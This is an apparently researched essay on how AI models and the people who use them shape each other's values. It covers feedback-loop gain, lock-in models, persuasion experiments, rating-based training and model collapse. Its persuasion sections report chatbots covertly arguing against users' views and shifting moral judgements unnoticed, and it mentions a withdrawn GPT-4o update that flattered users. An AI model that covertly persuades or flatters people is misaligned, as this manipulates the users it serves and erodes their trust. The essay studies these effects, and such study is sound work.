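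When society's response to a prediction jumps, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose a ministry relies on a model's forecast of the share of families who will care for a parent at home. If the forecast is below 50%, the ministry pays generous allowances and every family provides the care. If it is 50% or more, the ministry withdraws the money and no family does. Every forecast is therefore wrong, and retraining makes the model alternate between 0% and 100%. This example is adapted from Perdomo and colleagues. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that such jumps are common because institutions often act on cut-offs. Public schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a certain level, and the actual graduation rate jumps at that level.

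Farina and Perdomo prove that a company can always restore stability by drawing at random from a set of models. The ministry, for example, could switch between forecasts just above and just below 50%. About half of all families would then provide care, and no other forecast would fit the data better. This solves the company's problem, but the families still face a policy that keeps changing.

Competition can add further instability. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study several companies that all predict the same outcome. The companies' models can settle at a single stable point if they are updated cautiously, but can become unstable and even chaotic if they are updated too aggressively.

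Without further assumptions, a loop just over the threshold can have any pattern of equilibria that a continuous rule can have. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, start from any continuous rule *T* that turns one state into another. A loop that moves only a small fraction of the way from *x* to *T*(*x*) in each round has exactly the same equilibria as *T*, and its value of εβ/γ can be arbitrarily close to 1. Finding even one of these equilibria can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem that computer scientists do not expect to solve efficiently.

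The theorem also does not apply directly to language models, because the loss of a large neural network is not convex in its parameters. It is better read as a statement about gain, that the first model does not matter in the long run if people's responses to a model are weak enough compared with how firmly the data determine the next one.

### Fresh text as an anchor

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) avoids the difficulty about convexity by following a model's predictions instead of its parameters. A perfectly trained language model reproduces the distribution of words in its training text. Suppose that a tenth of each new training set comes from a source that never changes, and that the current model wrote the rest. Each round then removes a tenth of the remaining difference between the model and the source. Half of the first model's influence is gone after seven rounds,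 and nine tenths after 22. If the current model writes the whole training set, every later model is the same as the first.

The first model's influence can still disappear if the fresh share shrinks over time, as it might if AI-written text spread across the web, provided the share does not shrink too quickly. Hardt proves that the influence disappears only if the fresh shares over all future rounds add up to infinity. If each round's share is 10% divided by the round number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the total is infinite and the influence eventually disappears. If the share instead halves each round (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the total is only 20%, and about 81% of the original difference remains permanently.

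Companies also tend to add new text to old text without discarding any. If a tenth of each addition is fresh and everything stays in the pool, the first model's influence halves only when the number of rounds grows about a thousandfold. It fades this slowly because late additions are small relative to the pool, as in an urn model.

The effect of the first model fades in Hardt's loop because the response is linear. Model-written text repeats the model's values without exaggerating them, so any steady supply of fresh text brings the gain below 1. Where people exaggerate a model's output, a company can lower the gain by penalising extreme predictions during training. In Hardt's basic model, a penalty of size δ divides the gain by 1 + δ, so a gain of 1.5 becomes 0.75 when δ is 1. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty strong enough to guarantee a single stable point may eliminate the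 equilibria that mattered. The penalty also shrinks the predictions. According to Hardt, repeated retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives but not the absolute numbers.

All of this assumes that the fresh source never changes. If AI has already influenced the people who write the new text, the anchor's true weight is smaller than the share of human-written text.

### Two models of lock-in

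Qiu et al. and Tomašev et al. both model a population that exchanges views with AI, and both warn of lock-in, but the term refers to quite different behaviour in the two models.

In the model by Qiu and colleagues, the group becomes confident of a false value when the gain exceeds 1. The gain in this model is the number of people, multiplied by the weight each person gives to the AI adviser's opinion and by the weight the adviser gives to each person's. The researchers ran 15 simulations at each of three gains. At 0.9, the runs converged on the truth. At 1.0, they still tended towards the truth, but the group became overconfident. At 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

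The runs differ because of how confidence builds up. Below the threshold, the group's confidence grows in proportion to the number of measurements, as it should. Above it, each trip round the loop multiplies the existing confidence, which soon grows so large that a new measurement hardly counts. In a simplified version of the update rule, with one measurement per trip and a gain of 1.1, the first seven measurements supply about half of the weight in the final belief, however long the process goes on. If those measurements happened to be too high, the final belief is probably too high as well.

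Unlike the S-shaped loop, this model has no fixed pair of attractors. The group can settle on any value, much as a Pólya urn can, though values near the truth are more likely. Qiu and colleagues extend the theorem to weights that differ between people and change slowly over time, so the result holds even if some people trust the adviser more than others. It still depends on people continuing to count the adviser's growing confidence as independent evidence, even when their own measurements keep pointing to a different value.

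All the equations in Tomašev and colleagues' model are linear, and they prove that when the environment is fixed, the system is stable for every positive setting of its parameters. It therefore has only one stable outcome, and the "lock-in" is a delay in reaching it. At their default settings, a sudden gap between users and the environment takes about 25 time steps to halve, compared with 14 without an assistant. Remedies such as an assistant whose pull weakens after a shock would shorten the delay without changing where the population ends up.

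In one extension, the developer writes fixed values into every assistant, which moves the single attractor. If an assistant is drawn to the developer's values as strongly as to its user's, with other settings at their defaults, users end up halfway between the environment and the developer's values. With the environment at 70% and the developer at 30%, the population settles at 50%. The effect lasts only as long as the specification does. If a later company writes 70% into the assistants, the population moves to 70%, regardless of the earlier specification.

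Other extensions allow more than one outcome. If people listen only to others whose views are close to their own, the population can split into clusters that hold different values indefinitely, which Tomašev and colleagues call "multi-stable equilibria".

The two papers therefore disagree over whether AI's influence compounds. In the first model, agreement makes everyone more confident, which makes new evidence less likely to change the shared belief. In the second, the assistant has no further influence once it and people agree.

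### When institutions follow opinion

The conclusion that there is one attractor depends on a fixed environment. In the extension where the environment follows the population, Tomašev and colleagues show that the assistants slow the whole society down. They do not report what happens if no outside force moves the environment, but this can be derived from their equations in a few lines.

Let *V* be the average value in the population, *M* the average of the assistants' pictures of their users, and *E* the environment. Influence between friends cancels out in the population average. With no outside drift, the three change at these rates:

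- *V* changes at α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)
- *M* changes at λ(*V* − *M*)
- *E* changes at κ(*V* − *E*)

Here κ is the speed at which institutions respond to opinion, and the other symbols are the strength of the assistant's pull (α), the speed at which it updates (λ) and the strength with which users learn from the environment (*w*). Multiply the second rate by α/λ and the third by *w*/κ, and add all three together. Everything cancels, so the quantity

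*V* + (α/λ)*M* + (*w*/κ)*E*

never changes. The three variables converge on a common value, and because the sum is conserved, that value is a weighted average of where they started, with weights of 1, α/λ and *w*/κ.

By default, α and λ are both 0.1 and *w* is 0.05. The paper gives no default for κ. If κ is also 0.05, institutions follow voters as fast as voters learn from institutions, all three weights are equal, and the first model's values count for one third of the final outcome.

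Suppose that opinion and institutions both start at 50% and that every new assistant begins with the same default. The society ends at 60% if that default is 80%, and at 40% if it is 20%. In the model, this 20-point gap never closes, even though the assistants keep learning from their users. The gap would be about 5 points if assistants updated five times as fast, and about 9 points if institutions responded five times as slowly.

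These equations produce path dependence without lock-in. They have a continuous line of equilibria, and the society stays wherever the last disturbance left it. A later event can push it along the line as easily as the first model did. For example, a television drama that moved opinion by nine points would move the final outcome by three points.

The result also depends on there being no anchors at all. If a fixed condition, such as the number of working-age adults, pulls institutions towards a particular value at a rate of only 0.001 per time step, there is a single attractor again and the first model's influence eventually disappears. But in the long run that influence halves only about every 2,100 time steps, compared with about every 32 when the environment is fixed. A society whose institutions mostly follow opinion could therefore be influenced by its first AI models for a very long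 time, even though it would reach the same long-run outcome whichever models came first.

### How a starting point can stop mattering

A society with several equilibria need not depend on its starting point forever. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish (2007) give one reason in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, which models a chain of learners, each learning a language from what the previous one said. All the learners start with the same prior, meaning the probabilities they assign to the possible languages before hearing any evidence. Each learner updates these probabilities on what it hears, then picks a language at random using the updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain grows, the probability that a learner speaks each language converges to that language's prior probability, whichever language the first learner spoke.

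The same argument applies to views about what people owe their parents. Suppose each learner starts by giving the strong-duty view a probability of 60%, then hears one remark from the previous learner, which reflects that person's real view 80% of the time. If the first person holds the strong-duty view, the probability that the second does too is 74%, falling to 65% for the third and 62% for the fourth. If the first holds the limited-duty view, the probabilities that the next three hold the strong-duty view are 39%, 53% and 57%. Both sequences approach 60%, and would do so much more slowly if each learner heard dozens of remarks.

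In a loop between people and AI, humans and models take turns as learners, so the predispositions of both last. A company could therefore leave a permanent mark through the way it builds every model, even if the opinions of its first model disappear. The result changes when learners always choose the most probable language instead of picking at random. Griffiths and Kalish found that the outcome then depends on how much evidence passes between generations as well as on the prior. Each learner in the chain also has a single teacher, whereas a language model learns from a whole population at once and so may behave more like the S-shaped loop.

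Chance is the other reason. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) studies people who choose between conventions, such as driving on the left or right, by looking at a sample of what others did recently. If they never make mistakes, the population can settle on either convention and stay there. If they occasionally do, a run of mistakes will sooner or later tip the population from one to the other. The process is then ergodic, meaning that the long-run share of time spent in each convention does not depend on where the population began. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends almost all its time in the convention that takes the most mistakes to leave.

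A large population can take a very long time to cross from one attractor to the other. If people in the S-shaped loop with *k* = 6 reconsider one at a time, each choosing at random with the probability that the curve gives, the average wait for a crossing roughly triples with every ten people added. Going from 100 people to 1,000 multiplies it by about 10⁴⁵. Independent individual choices would therefore never move a whole country from 7% to 93% in any period that matters, so the first model's influence would be effectively permanent.

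Shocks that affect everyone at once do not average out in a larger population. A war, a collapse in the supply of carers or a change in the default of a widely used model could push a society across the boundary between stable outcomes in a few years. More noise usually makes transitions between two stable states more frequent, but not always. *Dynamics of feedback Ising model* (2025) describes systems in which the strength of mutual influence depends on the current state. In some of these systems, noise creates the two stable states, and transitions can then become rarer as the noise increases.

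The cases differ in what becomes of the first model's influence:

| Long-run behaviour | When it arises | What happens to the first model's influence | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attractor | The gain is below 1 everywhere, or an anchor removes the other equilibria | It disappears, though possibly very slowly | S-shaped loop with *k* = 3, or with *k* = 6 and an anchor above one third; Tomašev and colleagues with a fixed environment; Hardt with a steady share of fresh text |
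| Several attractors | The gain is above 1 near a boundary and below 1 near each attractor | It lasts if the model moved society across a boundary, until a large enough shock moves it back | S-shaped loop with *k* = 6 and a weak anchor or none |
| A continuum of resting points | Nothing outside the loop pulls towards a particular value, or the loop's own confidence outweighs whatever does | Part of it lasts; later events count equally if influence stays constant, and hardly at all if confidence keeps growing | Equations of Tomašev and colleagues with an environment that only follows opinion; Qiu and colleagues above their threshold; a model trained only on its own output |
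| No attractor | People react strongly against the model, or institutions act on a cut-off | Values keep moving; the start may affect only the timing of the swings | Downward S-shaped curve with *k* = 6; the ministry's allowances |

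## How strongly do AI models and their users move each other?

Whether a value feedback loop has one stable outcome or several depends largely on its gain. A simple formula shows what researchers would have to measure to estimate it:

gain = *r* + *h* × *m*

Here *r* is the share of a shift in opinion that would last until the next model arrives if the models stayed even-handed. The influence of models on people is *h*, the number of points opinion moves for each point a model's answers lean to one side. The influence of people on models is *m*, the number of points the next model's answers move for each point opinion has moved.

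Suppose that half of any shift in views on elder care would last until the next model. If *h* is 0.1 and *m* is 2, the gain is 0.7, and the shift shrinks with each cycle. If *m* is 6, the gain is 1.1, and the shift grows. Many experiments bear on *h*, but hardly any on *m*.

### From model to person

Most measurements of *h* concern policy opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked paid online participants to rate their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging messages with a human or AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders moved agreement by about 14 points more than the control conversation did. The figure was about 8 points for champion debaters and about 7 for professional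 canvassers, although the debaters had three weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They replied almost at once with nearly 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited them to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against an AI. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, better than the number of accurate claims did. If quantity does explain the advantage, *h* depends on how much argument a user reads, and an ordinary answer about a parent's care may contain little argument for either view of filial duty.

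A value feedback loop depends partly on how much of the shift remains when a company trains its next model. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the positions again. The effect of the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, participants who had chatted with an AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children than the control group did. When the researchers offered them a new bonus about four and a half months later, they found no remaining effect.

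*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, almost none would remain after ten months, yet about a seventh did in the newer study. A small part of the shift may therefore last much longer than the rest, although the two studies used different models and participants.

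Other political experiments have found sizeable immediate effects. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments during elections in Canada and Poland produced larger shifts.

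Models learn from what people post and how they rate answers, so the loop also depends on what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) finds that conversations with AI can change political behaviour as well as attitudes. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that the two effects need not go together, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to act.

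### Everyday use

In these experiments, the researchers told the model to persuade and paid the participants to take part. Neither happens when someone asks a chatbot for advice about her mother. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The others had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

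The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation.

A default may have even less influence when nobody has told the model to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models instructed to argue a side with models that only gave information. The pooled estimate was a shift of 3.5 points towards the model's position. The shift was large when models were instructed to argue. Informational conversations had no detectable effect, and that result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.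 However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which ordinary chatbot conversations did shift political views.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects found in studies have not led to persuasion in the real world, even though every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. This is good evidence against dramatic effects, but weaker evidence against a slow shift of a point or two across a whole population, which would be hard to notice without a comparison group.

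### Moral judgements and co-writing

Opinions on economic policy may be a poor guide to values such as filial duty. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested moral judgements directly. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5, and for strictness if it was below 5. For another four acts, a different chatbot kept to neutral subjects.

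Two weeks later, the ratings that the chatbot had argued down were still about 0.7 points lower (about 8% of the scale's range), and those it had argued up were still about 1.5 points higher (about 19%). Ratings in the neutral condition hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing, which suggests that most did not notice the attempt to influence them.

The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, however, and people who had given an extreme rating partly by accident would have drifted that way without persuasion. The neutral condition could hide this drift, because movements down from high ratings and up from low ones would cancel out in its average. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. The changes in ratings had little consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the same acts, so it is unclear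 how deeply their values had changed. The experiment was also too small and, at two weeks, too short to show whether the shift would last until a company released its next model.

Models can also influence people by helping them write. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated model changed their views on policy. Teng and colleagues cite newer work in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias.

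Co-writing can also pass a model's leanings to later models without changing anyone's mind, an effect that *h* leaves out. Suppose a woman lets a chatbot draft a post about her mother's care and keeps its emphasis on family duty because the post reads well. Her own opinion may not change, but later models may learn from the post.

### From person to model

A change in what people publish reaches a model only when the company gathers new text and adds it to decades of older writing. Ratings of a model's answers change it faster but can come from far fewer people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank example answers for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

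Ordinary users' ratings can also affect a model's behavior. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a training signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

Companies may also train on conversations. OpenAI has said since 2023 that it may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. By default, it does not train on what developers send through its API, which lets other software use its models. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that individual Claude users could choose whether it trained on their chats.

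Part of the feedback loop doesn't require retraining the model, because an assistant that remembers past conversations could learn a user's values and start to reinforce them within days.

The size of *m* depends on whether training exaggerates people's opinions or dampens them. In the standard method of training on ratings, the company uses the raters' choices to give each answer a score. It then trains the model to get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Suppose the earlier model recommends family care and paid care equally often, and a share *p* of raters prefer the answer that recommends family care. In theory, the odds that the trained model recommends family care are then

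(*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β),

where β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split, so 55% of raters become 55% of answers. With β = 0.1, 55% of raters become 88% of answers. Near an even split, *m* equals 1/β, which is 10 in this example.

A written specification can instead keep *m* close to 0, however much opinion moves, by requiring the model to explain both views whenever a user asks about a contested question. Companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to calculate *m* for a particular value question, so *m* could lie anywhere in this wide range.

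### A simulated loop

Qiu and colleagues proved that one kind of loop settles on false beliefs above a threshold. They also simulated a loop with language models in place of people. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, each held an opinion on a question from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority," another copy of the same model that could see the group's opinions, and then restated their own. A larger model scored each opinion from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

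The average opinion on whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier began near 0.5 and ended around 0.9. In all eight runs, which covered four topics and different starting opinions, the groups clustered near 0.1 or 0.9.

This would demonstrate two attractors only if the same question, with the same starting opinions, sometimes ended near 0.1 and sometimes near 0.9. The paper reports no such case. Each question might have a single end point that depends on the text GPT-4.1 nano tends to generate about it. One group began by strongly agreeing that a shrinking workforce harms future generations and ended up believing the opposite. A loop that amplified early leads would normally have strengthened that majority. The reversal looks more like what happens in the chains of learners that Griffiths and Kalish studied, which end up reflecting the learners' shared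 predispositions.

In a simpler version, the agents updated numerical beliefs by a fixed rule, and only the authority was a language model. They started evenly balanced on whether Barack Obama was a good president and ended 89% confident that he was. Here too, the outcome could reflect the authority's own leaning.

The instructions in the main simulation also pushed opinions towards the extremes. They told each agent to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, though some groups still ended up with hedged opinions. The instructions also presented the authority as an expert and told each agent how much to trust it. Agents never received new evidence from outside the loop that could anchor their opinions.

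An earlier simulation, which the researchers discarded, did reach different outcomes from the same start. Simulated users asked a tutor about statements in a shared list, added what they learned, and could move statements up or down in importance. Only the top 100 statements remained after each round. In one of three runs, statements about research integrity dominated the whole list from about round 700. In another, statements about the thalamus, a part of the brain, did so from about round 1,900. No topic took over in the third.

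When the researchers removed the limit of 100 statements, the effect disappeared. A list of fixed length keeps losing statements, and a topic that has vanished is unlikely to return, so one topic can come to dominate by luck even if users and tutor do not reinforce each other's values. Something similar could happen if a company trained each model on only a limited amount of recent text. But the simulation shows only that chance can determine what a group talks about, not which side it takes.

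### The WildChat logs

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through an independent website over about a year. A language model extracted the concepts in each conversation, and the researchers singled out the 2.5% most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. They arranged the concepts in a tree that runs from general to specific. Their measure of diversity is higher when two concepts picked at random from users' messages tend to lie on more distant branches.

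Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo. If talking to a model narrowed people's thinking, diversity should have fallen with both models. The researchers suggest that users may have shifted some kinds of work from one model to the other, but doubt that this explains the difference in value-laden concepts.

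To separate the effect of new model versions from other trends, the researchers used a regression kink design, which tests whether the slope of a trend changes abruptly at a known date. They fitted one smooth curve to the data before each date on which the website switched to a new version of a model, and another to the data after it. Gradual influences, such as a changing mix of users, should bend the curve slowly, so an abrupt change in slope suggests that something on that date caused it. Diversity turned downwards at all three switches that the data cover, but for one of them, to a version of GPT-3.5-turbo, the result depended on how the researchers measured diversity.

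The method can mislead if something else changed on the same date. The website usually switched some time after OpenAI released a version, so news about the release is less likely to explain a kink. But a new version may write differently, refuse different requests or handle different tasks, and any of these could change what people ask about. A kink could then appear even if the new version had learned nothing from users.

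The researchers assume that each version was trained on newer human data, but the logs don't show whether this is true. They accept that OpenAI may not have trained on the WildChat conversations, which reached its models through the API. Their argument requires only that WildChat users resemble ChatGPT users in general.

They also followed the most active 1% of users individually and estimated whether each user's diversity fell with more version changes, controlling for date, language, conversation length and other factors. The estimates were negative for all six measures of diversity, but only two were statistically significant. The table gives the *p*-value for each, which is the probability of an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if version changes had no effect.

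| Measure of diversity | *p*-value |
|---|---|
| Distance in the tree, all conversations | 0.495 |
| Distance in the tree, without messages that follow a template | 0.353 |
| Distance in the tree, value-laden concepts only | 0.070 |
| Height in the tree at which two value-laden concepts join | 0.983 |
| How evenly value-laden concepts are spread over topics | 0.035 |
| How little conversations overlap in value-laden topics | 0.030 |

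The result on the researchers' main measure, the distance in the tree between value-laden concepts, narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The six measures also come from overlapping sets of conversations, so their agreement on direction is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

A more basic problem is that the diversity of concepts people discuss doesn't show what they value. If many users began to discuss elder care, this diversity would fall even if they disagreed about the subject more than before.

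### Is the gain above 1 anywhere?

The chatbot in the experiment by Velez and colleagues always argued one side, which puts it 50 points from an even split. It moved opinion by 1 point in eight weeks, so *h* is roughly 0.02. If the effect kept building for a year without fading, *h* would be about 0.13. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a single open conversation left a shift of 1.9 points after five to ten months, which gives an *h* of about 0.04. The two studies used different scales and questions, so these figures give only an order of magnitude.

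If *h* is 0.13, the highest estimate, and half of a shift in opinion would last a year by itself, the gain exceeds 1 only if the next model moves by almost four points for every point of opinion. If four fifths of the shift would last, about one and a half points are enough. The model could move by either amount if a company trains heavily on ratings and the population is near an even split, but not if a specification keeps the model even-handed. The estimate of *h* is probably too high for a model's ordinary default behavior, which is not meant to persuade, but it leaves out the effect of text that people publish with a model's help.

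Laboratory work comes closest to showing a gain above 1 in people. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot in which interacting with AI amplified people's biases, but they note that experiments like these use artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two categories.

None of this research shows a gain above 1 for moral or political values in a real population, but it doesn't rule one out, mainly because *m* is unknown. An AI company could measure the whole loop by giving two random groups of users opposite defaults, training a new model on each group's later ratings, and comparing the results. Qiu and colleagues call for AI companies to run randomised experiments on their own chatbots. They suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, although this alone would measure only the influence of models on people.

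## Does training on model-written text narrow the values that models represent?

Most research on training models on model-written text concerns model collapse, a loose term for damage that is usually lost facts or garbled prose. Minority values could disappear in the same way, either by chance or because models overrepresent more common views.

### Text that replaces older text

Suppose that 5% of the passages about ageing parents in a training set express the view that children owe their parents nothing. A model learns this share exactly and writes 100 new passages on the subject. About five should express this view, but three or eight would not be surprising. If there are three, and the company trains the next model only on the new passages, that model starts from 3%, and nothing pulls the share back towards 5%.

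The share wanders until it reaches 0% or 100% and stays there, because no model can learn a view that is missing from its training set. Each round leaves the share unchanged on average, so the average over many histories remains 5%. Since every history ends at 0% or 100%, the minority view takes over in 5% of them and vanishes in the other 95%. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, give the general rule that an outcome's chance of ending as the only one equals its starting share. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) explains why the constant average is misleading. A company trains one sequence of models, and in the paper's setting diversity vanishes from a single sequence with probability one.

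Collapse to a single outcome can take an extremely long time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that the expected number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the starting mix, a measure of how evenly it is spread. For a 95–5 split, this is about 40 generations with 100 passages and about 4,000 with 10,000. Since the world's public text contains roughly a quadrillion tokens, or pieces of words, they conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse.

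That figure is too optimistic for a single value question, because the relevant sample is only the passages about that question. There may be few of these, especially in the sets of example answers that companies use late in training. Very rare views can also disappear immediately. A random sample of 1,000 passages has about a 37% chance of missing a view found in one passage in 1,000.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the replacement case on OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every block of text, and trained the next model on those continuations. They repeated this for nine generations. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text badly, was 34 after training on the real articles and rose by 20 to 28 points over the generations. When the researchers included a random 10% of the original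 articles in every round, performance fell only slightly.

### Text that joins older text

Old text stays on the web when a new model appears. If a company adds model-written text to a growing pool, the process resembles a Pólya urn, in which late additions have little effect on the proportions. Suppose the pool begins with 100 human-written passages, 5% of them expressing the minority view, and each generation adds 100 more, drawn at random according to the pool's current proportions. The average final share is still 5%, and most runs end between 3% and 7%. The first batch of additions alone contributes nearly 40% of the variance in the final share, so the early rounds largely determine where the share ends up.

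Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024) trained language models with between 9 and 125 million parameters on a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a collection of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it for training the next model. Error on unseen stories rose over the generations for every model size when the new stories replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when they were added. Models still got worse, though more slowly, when the collection grew just as fast but contained only model-written stories, so the protection came from keeping the original text and not merely from having more data. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment did not test whether the variety in human writing survives.

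A model can also lose something rare while its average error stays low. In the same paper, image models trained on an accumulating set of celebrity photographs kept producing both men and women but stopped producing glasses and accessories. A view that 5% of people hold could disappear in the same way with little effect on a model's overall score.

### Exaggerating the commoner view

Sharpening, in which a model over-produces the more common answer, steadily lowers the less common view's share, whereas chance is as likely to raise a share as to lower it. Larger samples therefore do not prevent the loss from sharpening. The effect is naturally measured in log-odds, the logarithm of one view's share divided by the other's. Suppose that each generation multiplies the log-odds by 1.2. A view with a 40% share would fall only to 38% after one generation, a change that a survey of the model might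 easily miss, but to about 27% after five generations and 7.5% after ten. A view that started at 5% would appear in about one passage in 1,500 after five generations.

One source of sharpening is temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. When a view depends on a single word, a temperature of 0.8 multiplies the log-odds by 1.25. Shumailov and colleagues generated their text with a search for highly probable continuations, so their experiment probably combined sharpening with chance losses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that replacement raised error faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

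Human-written text in the training set limits this narrowing. The table assumes that the minority view keeps a 40% share of the human-written text in every training set, and that the previous model wrote the rest of the set, with the minority view's log-odds multiplied by 1.2.

| Model-written share of each training set | Where the 40% view settles |
|---|---|
| 24% | 39% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 80% | 24% |
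| 90% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% |

The view hardly moves until models write well over half of the text, and then it falls steeply.

### How much of the web models write

The 24% in the first row comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), in which Visokay, Pan and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many companies use for training. After correcting for the errors of two AI detectors, they estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

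Visokay and colleagues cite the firm Graphite, which found that the AI-written share of newly published English articles stopped rising between early 2025 and early 2026. The AI-written share of all pages can still rise as new pages accumulate.

AI text is also spread unevenly across sites. It appeared on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group of sites, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, which includes small businesses and personal sites. How much of it ends up in a model's training data depends on which sites a company selects. These figures also include pages that a model only edited, where the opinions may still be the author's.

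A company could try to filter the AI text out, but detectors make mistakes. One of the two detectors Visokay and colleagues used caught only about 15% of AI text in a multilingual test, so they applied it only to English pages. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) warns that filters may also be biased against uncommon language. Marginalised viewpoints are already rare in the data, so a careless filter could remove some of the text it should protect.

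Keeping the text from before chatbots is more dependable. The review *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to the original human text, rather than replacing it, provably limits how far models drift. Schaeffer and colleagues note that leading companies have already collected pre-chatbot text. But an old archive preserves old opinions. It has little on questions that chatbots created, and it would hold a model back if people changed their minds for good reasons.

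### The dispute about collapse

Researchers can agree on an experiment's results and still disagree about whether a model collapsed, because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including a catastrophic rise in average error, any rise at all, loss of variety and loss of rare material. They argue that the alarming scenarios depend on discarding all earlier data, which no company does. *Context Collapse* describes a proof of "strong" collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The two positions are compatible, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

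Researchers agree more about the loss of rare material. Even Schaeffer and colleagues, who are among the least alarmed and include a co-author of the accumulation experiment, expect models to lose some of it, though they say it is unclear how much or how fast. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), theoretical work suggests that recursive training cuts off the rare end of a distribution instead of thinning everything evenly. Most experiments use small models, which may be a poor guide to large ones. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse.

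### Rare words and minority values

A word is rare if it seldom appears in text, but whether a value is a minority value depends on how many people hold it. Nearly half of a population may hold an opinion that few people write about, while a small group may write a great deal about its own. A model may also be able to explain a view when asked, yet never offer it by default. Tests of vocabulary or factual recall are therefore poor measures of a model's value profile.

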